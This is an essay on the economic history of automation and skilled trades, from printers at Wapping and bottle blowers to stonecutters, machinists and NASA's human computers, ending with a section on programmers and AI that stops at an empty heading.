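### Wapping

London's compositors kept control of the keyboard longer than New York's. Their union, the National Graphical Association, insisted that only its members could type text for setting at the national newspapers. The publisher of *The Times* shut the paper for almost a year in 1978–79 in a dispute over new technology and staffing. When it reopened, journalists still could not set their own stories.

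The London unions knew what had happened in New York. The bookseller Richard Ford Manuscripts describes a leaflet, apparently English, that reprinted the *New York Times* report on the 1974 agreement. Its heading warned that the new policy would effectively abolish traditional newspaper printing, and called the article "compulsory reading" for members.

Rupert Murdoch's News International, which already owned the *Sun* and the *News of the World*, bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* in 1981. It later equipped a new plant at Wapping, in east London, which it said was for a new evening paper. The electricians' union helped it recruit people to run the plant. On 24 January 1986, after talks about working conditions broke down, about 5,500 members of the print unions went on strike. The company dismissed them and moved all four papers to Wapping, where most of its journalists agreed to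 work at computer terminals. It sent the papers out by lorry so that railway workers could not refuse to carry them. The unions gave up in February 1987. The dismissed workers received some compensation but did not get their jobs back.

The law helped the company a great deal. An employer could dismiss strikers without redundancy pay or having to answer claims for unfair dismissal, as long as it dismissed all of them. The Employment Acts of 1980 and 1982 had also limited lawful picketing to the strikers' own workplace, which Wapping was not, and allowed unions to be sued for damages. SOGAT, the largest union in the dispute, told its members at newspaper wholesalers not to handle the company's papers, and a court seized its funds when it would not withdraw the instruction.

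Wapping is a less clear example than New York of a machine making a skill unnecessary. Most of the people who lost their jobs were not compositors but clerks, press assistants, distribution workers and others. The company still needed people to run presses and bundle newspapers, and the law allowed it to replace these workers cheaply. The compositors were the only ones whose work had disappeared. Without direct text input, however, the company would also have needed several hundred typesetters, who would have been much harder to recruit and train in secret.

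### Comparing the two machines

The Linotype and cold type seem to have raised output by about the same amount. Hochwald cites estimates of four to ten times for each. The union also studied both machines early and trained its members to use them, so something else must explain the difference in outcome.

The most important difference was that employers had less need for printers. A trained compositor got enough extra work out of a Linotype to be worth a good wage. With computer terminals, publishers did not need compositors for news, because journalists had already typed the words. Printers could learn to use the terminals well, but that gave publishers no reason to employ them.

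Newspapers were also in a much weaker position than when the Linotype arrived. They had been growing then, partly because more people were reading them on their way to work. By the 1970s, readers and advertisers had been moving to television for years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had said in 1966 that a labour-saving machine can add jobs if lower costs increase sales enough, but will cut them if sales cannot grow.

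It is hard to say how much of the loss was due to television. But even if newspapers had doubled in size in the 1970s, journalists would have typed most of the extra news themselves. The trade would have had more advertisements to type and more pages to paste up, at least until editors could arrange pages on a screen, so growth would probably have slowed the trade's decline but not stopped it.

A change in US law also made it harder for unions to do what they had done in the 1890s. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 banned most boycotts of firms outside a dispute, as well as the closed shop, in which an employer agrees to hire only union members. But the act was already in force in 1962, when the New York printers shut the city's newspapers for nearly four months, so it does not explain why they were so much weaker by 1974.

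By October 1978, three months after the *Times* retired its Linotypes, a strike by New York's pressmen, who ran the printing presses, had kept the *Times* and the *Daily News* from publishing for 65 days. The Harvard Crimson's *N.Y. Papers and Union Accept Basic Principles* (1978) reported that the two sides were near a settlement that would guarantee regular pressmen's jobs and let the publishers reduce the workforce. Other unions were also on strike, so the pressmen may not have stopped the papers alone. The publishers could by then set a newspaper without printers, but they still needed pressmen to print it.

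## What separates the trades that kept their position from those that lost it?

Skilled workers did best when employers still needed their skill to run the new machine. Growing demand for the product helped, but it was not enough to save a trade when each machine replaced dozens of workers. Workers' understanding of the machine explains much less of the difference.

Barnett compared the Linotype with three machines that changed bottle-making and stonecutting. He wanted to know why some trades lost far more of their skill than others.

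### Barnett's five factors

He thought that five things decided how much skill a machine displaced:

1. **Speed of introduction.** How quickly employers install the machine, and how quickly inventors adapt it to everything the trade makes.
2. **Mobility within the trade.** How easily displaced workers can move to another branch of the trade, another town or the machine itself.
3. **Growth in demand.** How much more people buy once the machine has made the product cheaper.
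4. **Labour saved per machine.** How many handworkers it takes to match one person working with the machine.
5. **Carry-over of skill.** How far the handworker's skill improves what the machine produces.

The slow introduction of a machine protects workers only if people stop entering the trade. Suppose a trade has 10,000 members who each work for thirty years. About 330 retire each year, so over twelve years the trade could shrink by 4,000 without anyone losing his place. But if employers keep training a full number of apprentices, the trade does not shrink, and the newcomers suffer the losses that the older men escaped. Employers in the bottle trade had a good reason to keep training apprentices, because after a year an apprentice produced about as much as a qualified blower for half the piece rate.

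Demand also protects jobs less reliably than many nineteenth-century economists assumed. They expected cheaper goods to sell so well that a machine would usually create more jobs than it destroyed. Barnett replied that a machine cuts an article's labour cost by a larger percentage than its price, because the price also covers materials and the machine. Suppose hand labour makes up half the price of a one-dollar article, and a machine lets one worker do the work of four at the same wage. The labour cost falls from 50 cents to 12.5, so the price can fall no lower than 62.5 cents. To keep everyone employed, buyers would have to take four times as many articles at a discount of little more than a third.

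Barnett gave most weight to the size of the disturbance, by which he meant mainly how much labour each machine saved and how quickly the machine spread through the trade's products. Both depend on what engineers can build, and they usually vary much more than demand, which depends on what people want to buy, or mobility, which depends on whether workers can move house or learn another branch. A large disturbance would therefore usually outweigh any help from demand and mobility. In the bottle and stone trades, for example, one machine worker replaced between four and eighteen handworkers, while output at best doubled.

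His final comparison leaves out how much of the workers' skill carried over. That seems a mistake, because this also depends on how the machine works, and it can range from nearly all of the skill to none.

### The bottle blowers' three machines

The semi-automatic bottle machine, which came into wide use from 1898, needed two skilled men. One gathered molten glass from the furnace. The other cut it off and worked a lever that pressed the top of the jar into shape and let in compressed air to blow the rest. Together they could make 4,300 quart fruit jars a day, while three hand blowers made 3,600, so each man made less than twice as many as a hand blower. Barnett's usual figure of four times a hand blower's output fits the later machines, which needed only one man.

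By 1905 about 250 of these machines were doing work that would have required 1,500 hand blowers, a quarter of the 6,000 in the trade in 1897. Yet almost nobody had to leave the trade. The machines needed about 1,000 operators, and the number of hand blowers grew to 9,000 because Americans were buying far more bottles. Most of this growth in demand had nothing to do with the machine. People were drinking more bottled beer, for example, and had come to prefer food packed in glass because it seemed more hygienic.

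Some blowers still lost the use of their skills. A man who had specialised in fruit jars could not easily switch to beer bottles, and blowers who took jobs on the machines probably earned about half their old pay at first. But by 1905, skilled operators earned as much on average as hand blowers. Some of a blower's skill was useful on the machine, and a good operator made more bottles.

Michael Owens, who invented the automatic machine that followed, had been a bottle blower. His machine sucked up its own glass and ran at the same speed no matter who tended it, so unskilled attendants were enough. By 1917 one machine could do the work of 54 hand blowers, or 18 for each attendant. Americans would have had to buy eighteen times as many bottles to keep as many people at work as before, but they bought about twice as many.

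The Owens machine spread slowly, partly because the company licensed it only to selected manufacturers. There were 8 in 1905–06 and 200 by 1917. Over those years skilled employment fell from 9,000 hand blowers and 1,000 machine operators to about 2,000 of each. (In one summary Barnett gives the fall as 9,000 to 4,000, which seems to leave out the operators of 1905.)

The Owens machine directly caused only part of the loss. It made nearly half the country's bottles in 1917, but total production had doubled since 1905, so the skilled men were still making about as many bottles as before. They needed 6,000 fewer people to do it because the semi-automatic machines had improved so much. The blowers' union had encouraged those machines, hoping that manufacturers who used them could compete with the Owens machine and would keep employing skilled men.

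In 1905 the union's president, Denis Hayes, said that workers in England had "fought desperately" against labour-saving inventions, "but always to their own disaster." His union did not try to stop the Owens machine. It tried to spread the remaining work over three shifts instead of two and to limit the number of apprentices. From 1909 it also accepted lower piece rates for bottles that the machine could make.

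Hayes had long argued that lower pay would not stop the machine. The manufacturers disagreed, arguing in 1909 that high wages for handwork kept imperfect machines profitable while inventors improved them, much as Robert Allen argues about the power loom. They asked for a 50 per cent wage cut and got cuts of 10 to 20 per cent on certain bottles. The union gave way because 3,000 blowers were out of work and it feared that national bargaining would collapse. Barnett found that the cuts saved hardly any jobs.

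Limiting apprentices earlier would have done more good. Barnett thought that a better apprenticeship rule could have kept a thousand or more men out of a shrinking trade. But the union lacked bargaining power more than foresight. In 1907 it warned employers that the new machines might soon leave blowers idle, but employers were short of blowers at the time and won the right to take one apprentice for every ten men instead of every fifteen. Two years earlier they had offered to take no apprentices, but only in return for a 15 per cent wage cut.

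From about 1917 a third kind of machine, which fed glass to the moulds automatically, replaced the semi-automatics. It needed rather more attention than the Owens. This time about a third of the 2,000 semi-automatic operators found work on the new machines, though for not much more than unskilled pay. There were more such jobs than on the Owens machines, and employers would pay a little extra for an experienced man. He also lost less by accepting, because an unskilled labourer earned about half a blower's wage by 1917, up from a third or a quarter in 1905.

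### The stonecutters' failed ban

The stone-planer smoothed building stone and cut mouldings, work that stonecutters had done with hammer and chisel. One man using it could do the work of about eight. It became common after 1895, and by 1915 about 1,000 planers were doing work that would have taken 7,000 or 8,000 stonecutters.

Demand did not help the stonecutters. The price of Indiana's Bedford limestone in Chicago fell from $1.85 a cubic foot in the late 1880s to about $1.13 in 1913, but builders were turning to concrete and terracotta, and the country used no more cut stone than before. Barnett estimated that the United States had between 20,000 and 25,000 stonecutters in 1900, and that planers and other new tools had displaced about half of them by 1915.

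Of the trades studied, the stonecutters tried hardest to keep a machine out. Chicago's union first limited the hours that planing machines (planers) could run, but contractors bought more of them. In June 1899 the union stopped the planers altogether, leaving more than $100,000 worth of machinery idle until after a building strike the next year. In 1900 the national union forbade members to ship machine-cut stone to cities where local unions had got rid of the planer.

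Stonecutters near the quarries had little reason to obey a ban on planed stone. The stone still needed some finishing by hand, and a ban would have moved that work from them to men in the cities. They finished the stone and said afterwards that they had not known where it was going. Contractors also set up rival unions that accepted the machine. The national union repealed its rules in 1908, and in 1913 it agreed to give up control of stone-working machinery in most places. In St Louis, however, stonecutters kept planers out until 1915 with the help of other building unions.

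Some of the stonecutters' opposition rested on wishful thinking about the machine. They claimed that planed stone rotted, though the trade had long known that properly planed stone lasted as well as hand-cut stone. In 1903 a local union secretary who had read about a crumbling building hoped to learn that a machine had cut the stone, because this would be a "splendid lever." The stonecutters' worst mistake, though, was to expect men in the quarry districts to give up work for the sake of men in the cities.

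The union might have done better to demand that stonecutters run the planers. It made this a rule in 1902, but by then employers had trained labourers for the job and did not want to replace them with more expensive men. Even winning every planer job would have saved few stonecutters' jobs, because the country had only about one planer operator for every ten stonecutters.

The stonecutters who kept their jobs did surprisingly well. Granite-cutters are a good comparison because they did similar work but the planer could not cut granite. If we join Barnett's two sets of wage figures, hourly pay in both trades rose by about 30 per cent between 1900 and 1914, while bricklayers' pay rose by about 42 per cent. The stonecutters could hold their rates because other building unions supported them. Hand blowers had no such support, and lower piece rates might keep their employers' expensive factories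 running. The blowers earned about seven dollars a day in 1924, the same as in 1907, while most American wages had more than doubled.

Barnett concluded that unions did much more to support the wages of workers who stayed in their trades than to help more workers stay. He doubted that differences in union policy explained much of why some of the trades he studied lost more jobs than others.

### Machinists and the choice of a design

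A machine's design can also determine whether employers need the old skill. Machinists, who cut metal parts on lathes and similar machine tools, knew their work very well, but they did not choose the system that automated it. *Forces of Production* (Noble 2011, first published in 1984) describes two possible systems. Under numerical control, a programmer in an office studied the drawing of a part and coded every movement of the machine onto a tape. Under record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its movements, which it could then repeat.

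Record-playback relied on a machinist for programming, and it was simpler than numerical programming because he could correct mistakes as he made the first part. Whoever wrote a numerical program had to anticipate everything, and someone still had to test it on the machine. But record-playback would not have saved every machinist's job, because its developers expected unskilled workers to load and unload the machine once the tape was made.

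General Electric developed a record-playback system in 1946–47, but it lost to numerical control. Noble argues that numerical control won because the US Air Force paid for much of the early work, engineers were attracted to the idea of a fully automatic factory, and managers wanted control over production, not because it was cheaper or better in an open market. He reports in *Social Choice in Machine Design* that the military spent $62 million on development alone. One designer of numerical systems objected to manual programming because it left speeds and the order of operations to men on the shop floor.

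The best evidence that the design mattered to workers comes from a 1968 British study by Erik Christenson, a technical consultant with the Trades Union Congress. He found that machinists kept control of automatic machines, and their old pay scale, only where the machines were programmed by hand on the shop floor. His evidence was thin, since he found just six machines using record-playback. He also doubted the arrangement would last, because most firms wanted to move such decisions to the planning office.

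Critics thought Noble had overstated the case. B. Kuttner, who ran Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote to The New York Review of Books in December 1984 that most numerically controlled machines were in small workshops, where an experienced machinist usually planned the job as well as running the machine. He called this "the opposite of deskilling." James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, also thought it exaggerated the harm to workers, but he disputed Kuttner's figures. A 1983 survey found that 60 per cent of the machines were in plants with more than a hundred employees. But small shops were buying more of them as prices fell, so Kuttner may have been describing where the trade was heading.

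Most academic reviews of the book were favourable, according to an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, *David F. Noble* (2011), but some historians had other objections. David Brody called its approach dogmatic and saw a gap between what the military wanted and what companies did. Merritt Roe Smith thought it neglected economic explanations. There was also a technical reason for numerical control, since it could in principle make shapes that no machinist could, though Noble thought people could handle more than 90 per cent of metalworking jobs.

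The critics are probably right that managers' wish for control was only one reason for choosing numerical control. But even their evidence suggests that the effect on machinists depended on who did the programming. Programmers needed much of what a good machinist knew. A 1960s paper published by UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, listed cutting speeds, tool life and vibration among the things they had to understand. The machinist might do the programming himself in a small shop, but a large aircraft factory could give it to someone in an office.

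### The computers who became programmers

Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. At NACA, the US government's aeronautics agency, women used slide rules and mechanical calculators to turn readings from wind tunnels and test flights into figures that engineers could use. NASA's *Dorothy J. Vaughan* describes the career of one of them, who joined NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia in 1943 and led its segregated unit of black women from 1949. When NACA became NASA in 1958, the agency abolished segregated units, and Vaughan joined a new division that worked with electronic computers. She became an expert in the programming language FORTRAN and stayed at NASA until 1971.

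According to Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer*, demand for human computers was falling, and Dorothy Vaughan and her colleagues faced losing their jobs. EBSCO's *Dorothy Johnson Vaughan* credits her with teaching herself and others FORTRAN so that they would be indispensable. Scientific American's *The Story of NASA's Real "Hidden Figures"* reports that women from her unit became engineers, programmers and managers.

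Of these cases, Vaughan's best supports the view that understanding a machine helps workers keep their position. She saw what the machine would do to her work, learned to use it in time, and helped others learn. She had no powerful union to protect her job, though as a supervisor she had long pressed for promotions and raises for the women who did the calculations.

She and her colleagues also had many skills that carried over to programming. Programming a calculation requires knowing the mathematics, and some of the women knew a lot of it. Physics Today's *What it took to be a NASA computer* describes a 1967 report by Katherine Johnson and colleagues that used matrices to predict a spacecraft's position on its way to the Moon. NASA also had an enormous amount of new calculation to do, so it needed programmers. Without that demand, learning FORTRAN would have been much less useful to the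 women.

Most human computers may not have been so fortunate. Smithsonian Magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018) says that electronic computers made the profession obsolete. The best-known accounts follow women who succeeded, so they don't show what share of the others became programmers, moved to other work or left the workforce.

### The trades side by side

The table includes the weavers and compositors as well. Its entries are judgements from the evidence, not measurements.

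| Trade and machine | Understanding | Carry-over of skill | Demand for the product | Organisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers, power loom | Good on the loom, poor on how to move Parliament | Little | Growing | Weak and scattered | Pay collapsed, then the jobs went |
| Hand compositors, Linotype | Good, with training to match | High | Growing fast after 1896 | Strong | Most kept the trade, but many older men lost it |
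| Compositors, photocomposition and computers | Good on the effects, weaker on electronics | Little, once journalists typed the news | Weak | Strong at first | Trade ended, though New York's printers kept their incomes |
| Bottle blowers, semi-automatic machine | Fair | Partial | Growing fast | Two rival unions | Few losses by 1905 |
| Bottle blowers, Owens machine | Good, but underrated its range | Almost none | Doubled | Strong | Skilled jobs fell by about 60 per cent |
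| Stonecutters, planer | Fair on the machine, poor on what a ban could do | Some, but little used | Flat | Weak nationally, with strong allies | About half displaced, while the rest largely kept up their wages |
| Machinists, numerical control | Very good on the work itself | High, if they did the programming | Expected to grow in the 1960s | Varied | Disputed, and better where machinists programmed |
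| Human computers, electronic computers | Good among those who learned to program | High | Growing | No powerful union | Occupation ended, but some moved into better work |

The best predictor of whether a trade kept its position is whether employers still had much use for its old skill after the machines arrived. Trades whose skill was of little use to employers lost their position, even if they had a strong union or a growing market. Demand is a poorer predictor, since sales of cloth and bottles grew while weavers and glassblowers were losing their livelihoods.

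Understanding the machine explains little about which trades kept their position, because most of these workers knew it fairly well. Their fortunes still ranged from near starvation to higher pay and shorter hours. Understanding seems to have helped most when workers could turn it into a skill that employers wanted, as the Linotype operators and NASA's programmers did. New York's printers also learned to use the new equipment in the 1970s, but few employers needed them to operate it.

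Photocomposition is also a problem for Barnett's emphasis on the size of the disturbance, because it seems to have saved about as much labour as the Linotype but had nearly the opposite result. He could fairly answer that photocomposition saved all the labour of setting news, since journalists now typed it themselves. But that makes it hard to separate the effect of saving labour from the effect of how much skill carried over. In his own four cases, too, the machines that replaced the most workers also used the least of their skill.

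### How far can we trust eight famous cases?

We have almost as many possible explanations as trades, so we could probably find some combination of causes that fits every row. We could also easily judge carry-over by who kept their jobs, which would make the pattern true by definition. The Linotype case is less open to this problem than most, because non-union offices usually chose printers too. We have little such evidence for the machinists.

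These trades are also well known partly because of what happened to them. Parliament investigated the weavers because they were desperately poor, and *Hidden Figures* made NASA's human computers famous because they had succeeded. Barnett chose trades with some of the oldest and strongest unions in the United States, whose journals and minutes gave him much of his evidence. Workers who adjusted quietly, or who had no union to record what they knew, are mostly missing from these cases. So are trades that badly misunderstood their machines, so we can't tell how much worse ignorance would have been.

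The most useful comparisons are within a single trade. The same bottle blowers' union faced three kinds of machine in about 25 years, and compositors' unions faced both the Linotype and the computer. In both trades, employers' need for the workers' skill declined much more than the workers' understanding did. These comparisons are still imperfect, because newspapers were also losing readers and advertisers by the 1970s, and Prohibition cut bottle production by a quarter.

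## Why does understanding a machine not by itself protect a wage?

Employers pay extra for a worker's understanding only if it makes the worker more useful than a cheaper replacement, or harder to do without. A simple bargaining formula shows what follows from this:

w = u + b(v − u)

Here w is the worker's wage, u is the wage of the cheapest adequate replacement, and v is the most the employer would pay to keep this worker instead of hiring the replacement. If the worker left, the employer would therefore lose v − u, and b is the worker's share of that amount, from zero to one. Understanding the machine is not a term in the formula, so it can raise the wage only by changing u, v or b.

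### A printer and a novice

Suppose a publisher earns 20 cents for every 1,000 ems of type, and a typesetting machine costs 30 cents an hour whoever operates it. A trained printer sets 4,000 ems an hour, worth 80 cents, so the publisher breaks even by paying him 50 cents an hour. A novice sets 2,500 ems, worth 50 cents, so the break-even wage is 20 cents. If novices earn 20 cents, u is 20 and v is 50. If b is one half, the printer earns 20 + ½ × (50 − 20) = 35 cents an hour.

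The printer sets only 1.6 times as much type as the novice, but the publisher could afford to pay him 2.5 times as much because the machine costs the same whoever runs it. Barnett made this point about the Linotype. If the machine cost 45 cents an hour, the publisher could afford to pay the printer 35 cents and the novice only 5. Hardly anyone would work for 5 cents, so the publisher would have to hire printers.

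Now suppose the machine sets its own pace, as the Owens bottle machine did. The printer and the novice produce the same amount, so v falls to 20 cents, the same as u. A printer who could draw every part of the machine from memory would still earn 20 cents, and bargaining harder would not help him, because there is no longer a gap between v and u to share.

The printer can also lose his advantage to other printers. Suppose many unemployed printers, all as good as he is, would take his job on the first machine for 25 cents. One of them is now the cheapest adequate replacement, so both u and v are 25 cents, and he earns 10 cents less although he knows as much as before. Teaching a whole trade to run a machine can therefore reduce what each member earns from knowing it, unless a union stops them from undercutting one another.

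### Do employers really pay for being hard to replace?

*Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) compared American firms whose first patent applications were initially allowed with similar firms whose first applications were initially rejected. A valuable patent raised a firm's surplus, meaning its profits and wages together, by about $12,400 per worker per year. Average pay rose by about $3,700, or roughly 29 cents for each extra dollar of surplus.

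Workers already at the firm when it applied for the patent gained much more, about 61 cents per dollar, while the starting pay of new hires did not detectably change. Kline and colleagues explain this by the cost of replacing established workers, which they estimate at about a year of a new hire's earnings. New hires have no such advantage over other applicants. The typical firm in the sample had only 17 employees and did specialised work, so the share may be smaller elsewhere.

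*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) studied German firms after the unexpected deaths of 34,000 workers. On average, the pay of the remaining staff rose, mainly for colleagues in the same occupation. If firms could easily replace people, a death should not affect the pay of those who remain. In an earlier version of the paper, Jäger and Heining also found that replacement costs were higher in labour markets with few suitable people to hire.

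### High pay gives employers a reason to automate

In the example, a publisher who pays the printer 35 cents an hour keeps 15 cents. Suppose an inventor offers him a machine that sets 4,000 ems by itself and also costs 30 cents an hour. If he paid a novice 20 cents an hour to mind it, he would keep 30 cents, so the new machine would be worth an extra 15 cents an hour to him. It would be worth an extra 30 cents if the printer had bargained his wage up to 50 cents, and nothing extra if the printer had been earning only 20.

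Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that, across whole economies, automation targets jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere, so workers lose the premium as well as the work. They estimate that automation accounts for 52 per cent of the rise in US inequality between groups of workers since 1980, and that lost premiums account for about a fifth of that share. Robert Allen describes the same process in his account of the power loom, a slow and clumsy machine that was worth developing because weavers' earnings were high.

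Workers who use their understanding to win a larger share may therefore hasten the arrival of the next machine. Asking for more can still be reasonable, since that machine may be years away or may never work, but the higher wage is not necessarily secure.

### Running the machine better

The most direct way to profit from understanding a machine is to get more out of it than other people can. This works only if the machine's output depends on its operator and the worker can get the job of running it. Both were true for hand compositors when the Linotype arrived.

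The semi-automatic bottle machine shows how the second requirement can matter more than the first. According to Barnett, everyone agreed that the machine needed skilled men, but they disagreed about whether bottle blowers were better at running it than gatherers and pressers, who worked in a related trade. The blowers got the jobs chiefly because their union applied pressure. Yet relatively few hand blowers took them, because they paid less than handwork, and most operators came through a special apprenticeship on the machine. By the time operators' wages had caught up with those of skilled blowers, many operators had never been hand blowers.

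### Leaving the trade in time

A worker who sees what a machine will do can leave the trade before wages fall. Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed some of the first mechanical computers, hoped that more workers would see such changes coming. In a passage Barnett quotes from the 1835 edition of his book on manufactures, Babbage wrote that greater knowledge "may enable them to foresee some of those improvements" that would affect the value of their labour. He also recommended savings banks and friendly societies (mutual insurance clubs), and suggested that members of a family work in different trades so that one machine could not ruin them all.

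This was sensible advice, but the workers who needed it most found it hardest to follow. Handloom weavers usually worked as a family on the same cloth, and by the 1830s they had little to save. The economist J. R. McCulloch thought in 1830 that a cotton weaver could easily switch to wool or linen, but some weavers could not spare the few days it took to learn another kind of cloth.

A blower who foresaw the Owens machine and left early for unskilled work would have given up about five dollars a day for as long as his old job would have lasted. If he had no better alternative, he should have stayed until his employer dismissed him. Foresight would have helped him mainly by giving him a reason to save money, learn another skill or keep his son out of the trade.

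Some displaced workers could move to another trade. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond on the cotton workers who rioted against spinning machines in 1779. No more such riots followed, probably because weaving soon offered work to anyone the machines displaced. These workers didn't need to understand the machines to benefit from the boom in weaving. But a young spinner who became a weaver in 1780 could still have been weaving when weavers' earnings collapsed.

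He could hardly have predicted that, and even unions with full-time officials had trouble predicting what would happen over much shorter periods. Barnett considered whether a union might accept lower pay for handwork until its members could move to other branches of the trade. He thought this could work in theory if the machine was only slightly cheaper and affected only a small part of the trade. In practice, he saw a difficulty in the union's "inability to gain exact knowledge of the facts sufficiently to forecast" what would happen. He also thought it impossible to predict how displaced workers would affect conditions for those who remained.

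A union would have had to know two things to forecast the effect of the Owens machine: that its capacity would more than treble in ten years, and that its owners would license it to only a few firms. Understanding how the machine worked in 1905 would not have revealed either. Workers had less time with other machines. Employers had largely finished introducing the stone-planer in about seven years, and the machines that fed glass to the moulds automatically in five.

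Employers could also deliberately withhold information from workers. Babbage observed that manufacturers who feared a strike tended to hide how many orders they had, so their workers could not see a slump coming. In such cases workers would already need enough bargaining power to obtain the information that would help them bargain.

### Inventing or owning the machine

Workers who understand a process may improve it, and some of the inventors in these trades had been craftsmen. But making money from an invention also requires capital and a way to stop others copying it. Richard Arkwright and Samuel Crompton both invented spinning machinery, but Arkwright became extremely rich, while Crompton, who invented the spinning mule, died poor. Acemoglu and Johnson, who contrast the two men, say the big profits went to people who could win a large share of the market and defend their patents.

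Workers could own a machine more easily when it was small. The spinning jenny could fit in a cottage. In about 1780, cotton spinners told a parliamentary committee that jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor", while the rich generally owned the patent machines used in factories. The spinners did not object to machinery they could own. As efficient machines became larger and more expensive, knowing how to use one was no longer enough to set up in business.

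Kline and colleagues found that in today's firms, a successful patent raised employed inventors' pay more than their coworkers' pay. But when the researchers excluded everyone who had ever been named on a patent, the established workers still gained about 48 cents per dollar of surplus, so being hard to replace paid well even for people who had invented nothing.

### Withholding know-how

Workers who know something their employer needs can refuse to use that knowledge until the employer pays more. One worker can do this alone if nobody else has the knowledge. Otherwise the workers have to organise, and even then it works only if the employer cannot easily manage without them.

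Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), described when a small group could raise its pay sharply by restricting its labour. He used plasterers as an example and gave four conditions:

1. Builders need plasterers and have no good substitute at a moderate price.
2. People who want houses will pay much more rather than go without.
3. Plasterers' wages are a small part of the cost of a house. If they make up 4 per cent, a 50 per cent rise adds only 2 per cent to the cost.
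4. Bricklayers, employers and others involved in building will accept much less rather than stand idle, which leaves more money for the plasterers.

The plasterers' power is limited because builders can use less plaster or find outsiders to do the work. New York's newspaper publishers could not produce a paper without their printers in 1963, but they could in 1974.

The third condition needs a correction, which the economist J. R. Hicks made and Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, explains. Being a small part of the cost helps workers only if customers can give up the product more easily than employers can replace the workers. In the simplest case, where builders can buy everything else at fixed prices, a 1 per cent rise in plasterers' pay reduces the demand for plasterers by this percentage:

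sη + (1 − s)σ

Here s is the plasterers' share of the cost of a house, η is the percentage fall in house sales when prices rise by 1 per cent, and σ measures how readily builders replace plasterers with other inputs. Suppose η is 0.5 and plasterers' pay rises by 1 per cent. If plasterers are hard to replace and σ is 0.1, demand for them falls by about 0.1 per cent when their share is 4 per cent, and by 0.3 per cent when it is half. If someone invents a good plastering machine and σ rises to 3, demand falls by 2.9 per cent for the group with the small share and 1.75 per cent for the group with the large one. The small group loses more because its pay hardly affects the price of a house, so demand for it depends almost entirely on how easily builders can replace it.

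Babbage described musket-barrel welders who seemed to be in a strong position but demanded too much. Welding the barrels by hand took unusual skill, and few welders were left after the Napoleonic Wars, which made it easier for them to act together. When their employers had a large order due by a fixed date, the welders went on strike for a rise that would have made the contract a heavy loss. One contractor had patented a way of welding barrels with rollers some years before, but it had not caught on, partly because hand welding was cheap. He now tried again and made it work, and the welders' wages fell permanently.

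Babbage thought the workers would probably have won a small rise. They had misjudged v in the formula because they did not know how good a substitute their employer could develop if he had to. Babbage disapproved of most strikes and chose his examples to discourage them, so this case may not have been typical.

The Flint Glass Workers, a strong and centralised American union, tried a similar approach with the semi-automatic bottle machine. They demanded the same piece rates for machine work as for handwork. An employer who agreed would have paid for the machine and saved nothing on labour, so the demand amounted to a ban. Barnett reports that employers moved the work to non-union plants or hired non-union men. He thought such resistance could succeed for a time if the machine saved little and the union controlled everyone else whose help was needed. Even then, he thought the union should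 use the delay to reduce the number of handworkers, which the Flint Glass Workers did not do.

### Persuading lawmakers

A law can raise wages or restrict a machine even when workers have little power over their employers. But workers then need votes or allies to give them power over legislators, and they need courts or officials willing to enforce the law. Britain's handloom weavers had allies in Parliament and understood its procedures well, but few of them could vote.

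Acemoglu and Johnson describe how cotton workers, frustrated by Parliament's lack of response, demanded political reform. Complaints about their treatment peaked in 1818 and 1819. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to support reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. When political power began to spread beyond the landowners, it went first to factory owners, whose interests conflicted with those of workers more directly than the landowners' did.

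### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the wage of someone who keeps a job, but not how many jobs there are. If a machine lets one worker do the work of 18, even a very generous wage for the worker who stays does not help the other 17.

Workers also want things other than pay. When employers began installing machines that fed glass automatically, some skilled operators chose to tend them. Barnett says they gave up piecework that paid eight dollars for an eight-hour day and in some cases accepted 35 cents an hour for twelve hours, or $4.20 a day. The new work was much easier, and they preferred it to looking for work in another town. Weavers who stayed at home accepted hard work and poor pay partly to keep their independence.

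Status and working conditions can also affect bargaining. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that monitoring technology may shift bargaining power towards employers, which would reduce b. In the patent study, men's pay rose much more than women's, which suggests that workers do not share equally in an employer's gain.

Some trades shared out their work by custom. In newspaper offices and bottle factories, a man who took a day off could choose his own substitute. When machines put printers out of work, employed men often chose to take days off so that others could earn something. An employer who hired whoever was cheapest would not have allowed this.

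Laws and contracts can keep a wage above what the formula predicts. By 1980, v for a New York newspaper printer was close to a typist's wage, but the 1974 agreement kept his pay far above it.

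## Are workers who understand AI keeping their position?

Experienced programmers in the United States are mostly keeping their jobs and pay, but beginners are finding it much harder to get hired. Translators have worked with machine translation for years, but many have still lost work and income. The evidence on both trades is recent, and researchers disagree about how much of the change AI has caused.

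### What do programmers understand about AI?

Programmers use AI more than almost anyone else. Computing and mathematical occupations employ 3.4 per cent of American workers (Crane and Soto, *AI and Coder Employment*, 2026). In early 2025, those occupations accounted for more than a third of individual users' queries to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Even so, programmers understand AI models less completely than the weavers understood power looms. A weaver could watch a loom and see why a thread had broken. A programmer learns from experience which tasks a model does well. Someone who builds models also knows how to choose the training data, and how training adjusts billions of numbers until the output improves. But nobody picks those numbers one by one, and even the builders usually can't explain why a model wrote one line of code and not another. London's compositors felt just as lost with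 computers in the 1970s, but they could call a technician who understood the circuits.

Knowing how to program has not helped people predict the job market either. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, report that about 7.1 per cent of recent American graduates in computer science and computer engineering are unemployed. Graduates in philosophy and art history are more likely to have jobs. This is partly because so many students enrolled in computing during the boom. Job advertisements for software developers on Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November.

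### Is the trade shrinking?

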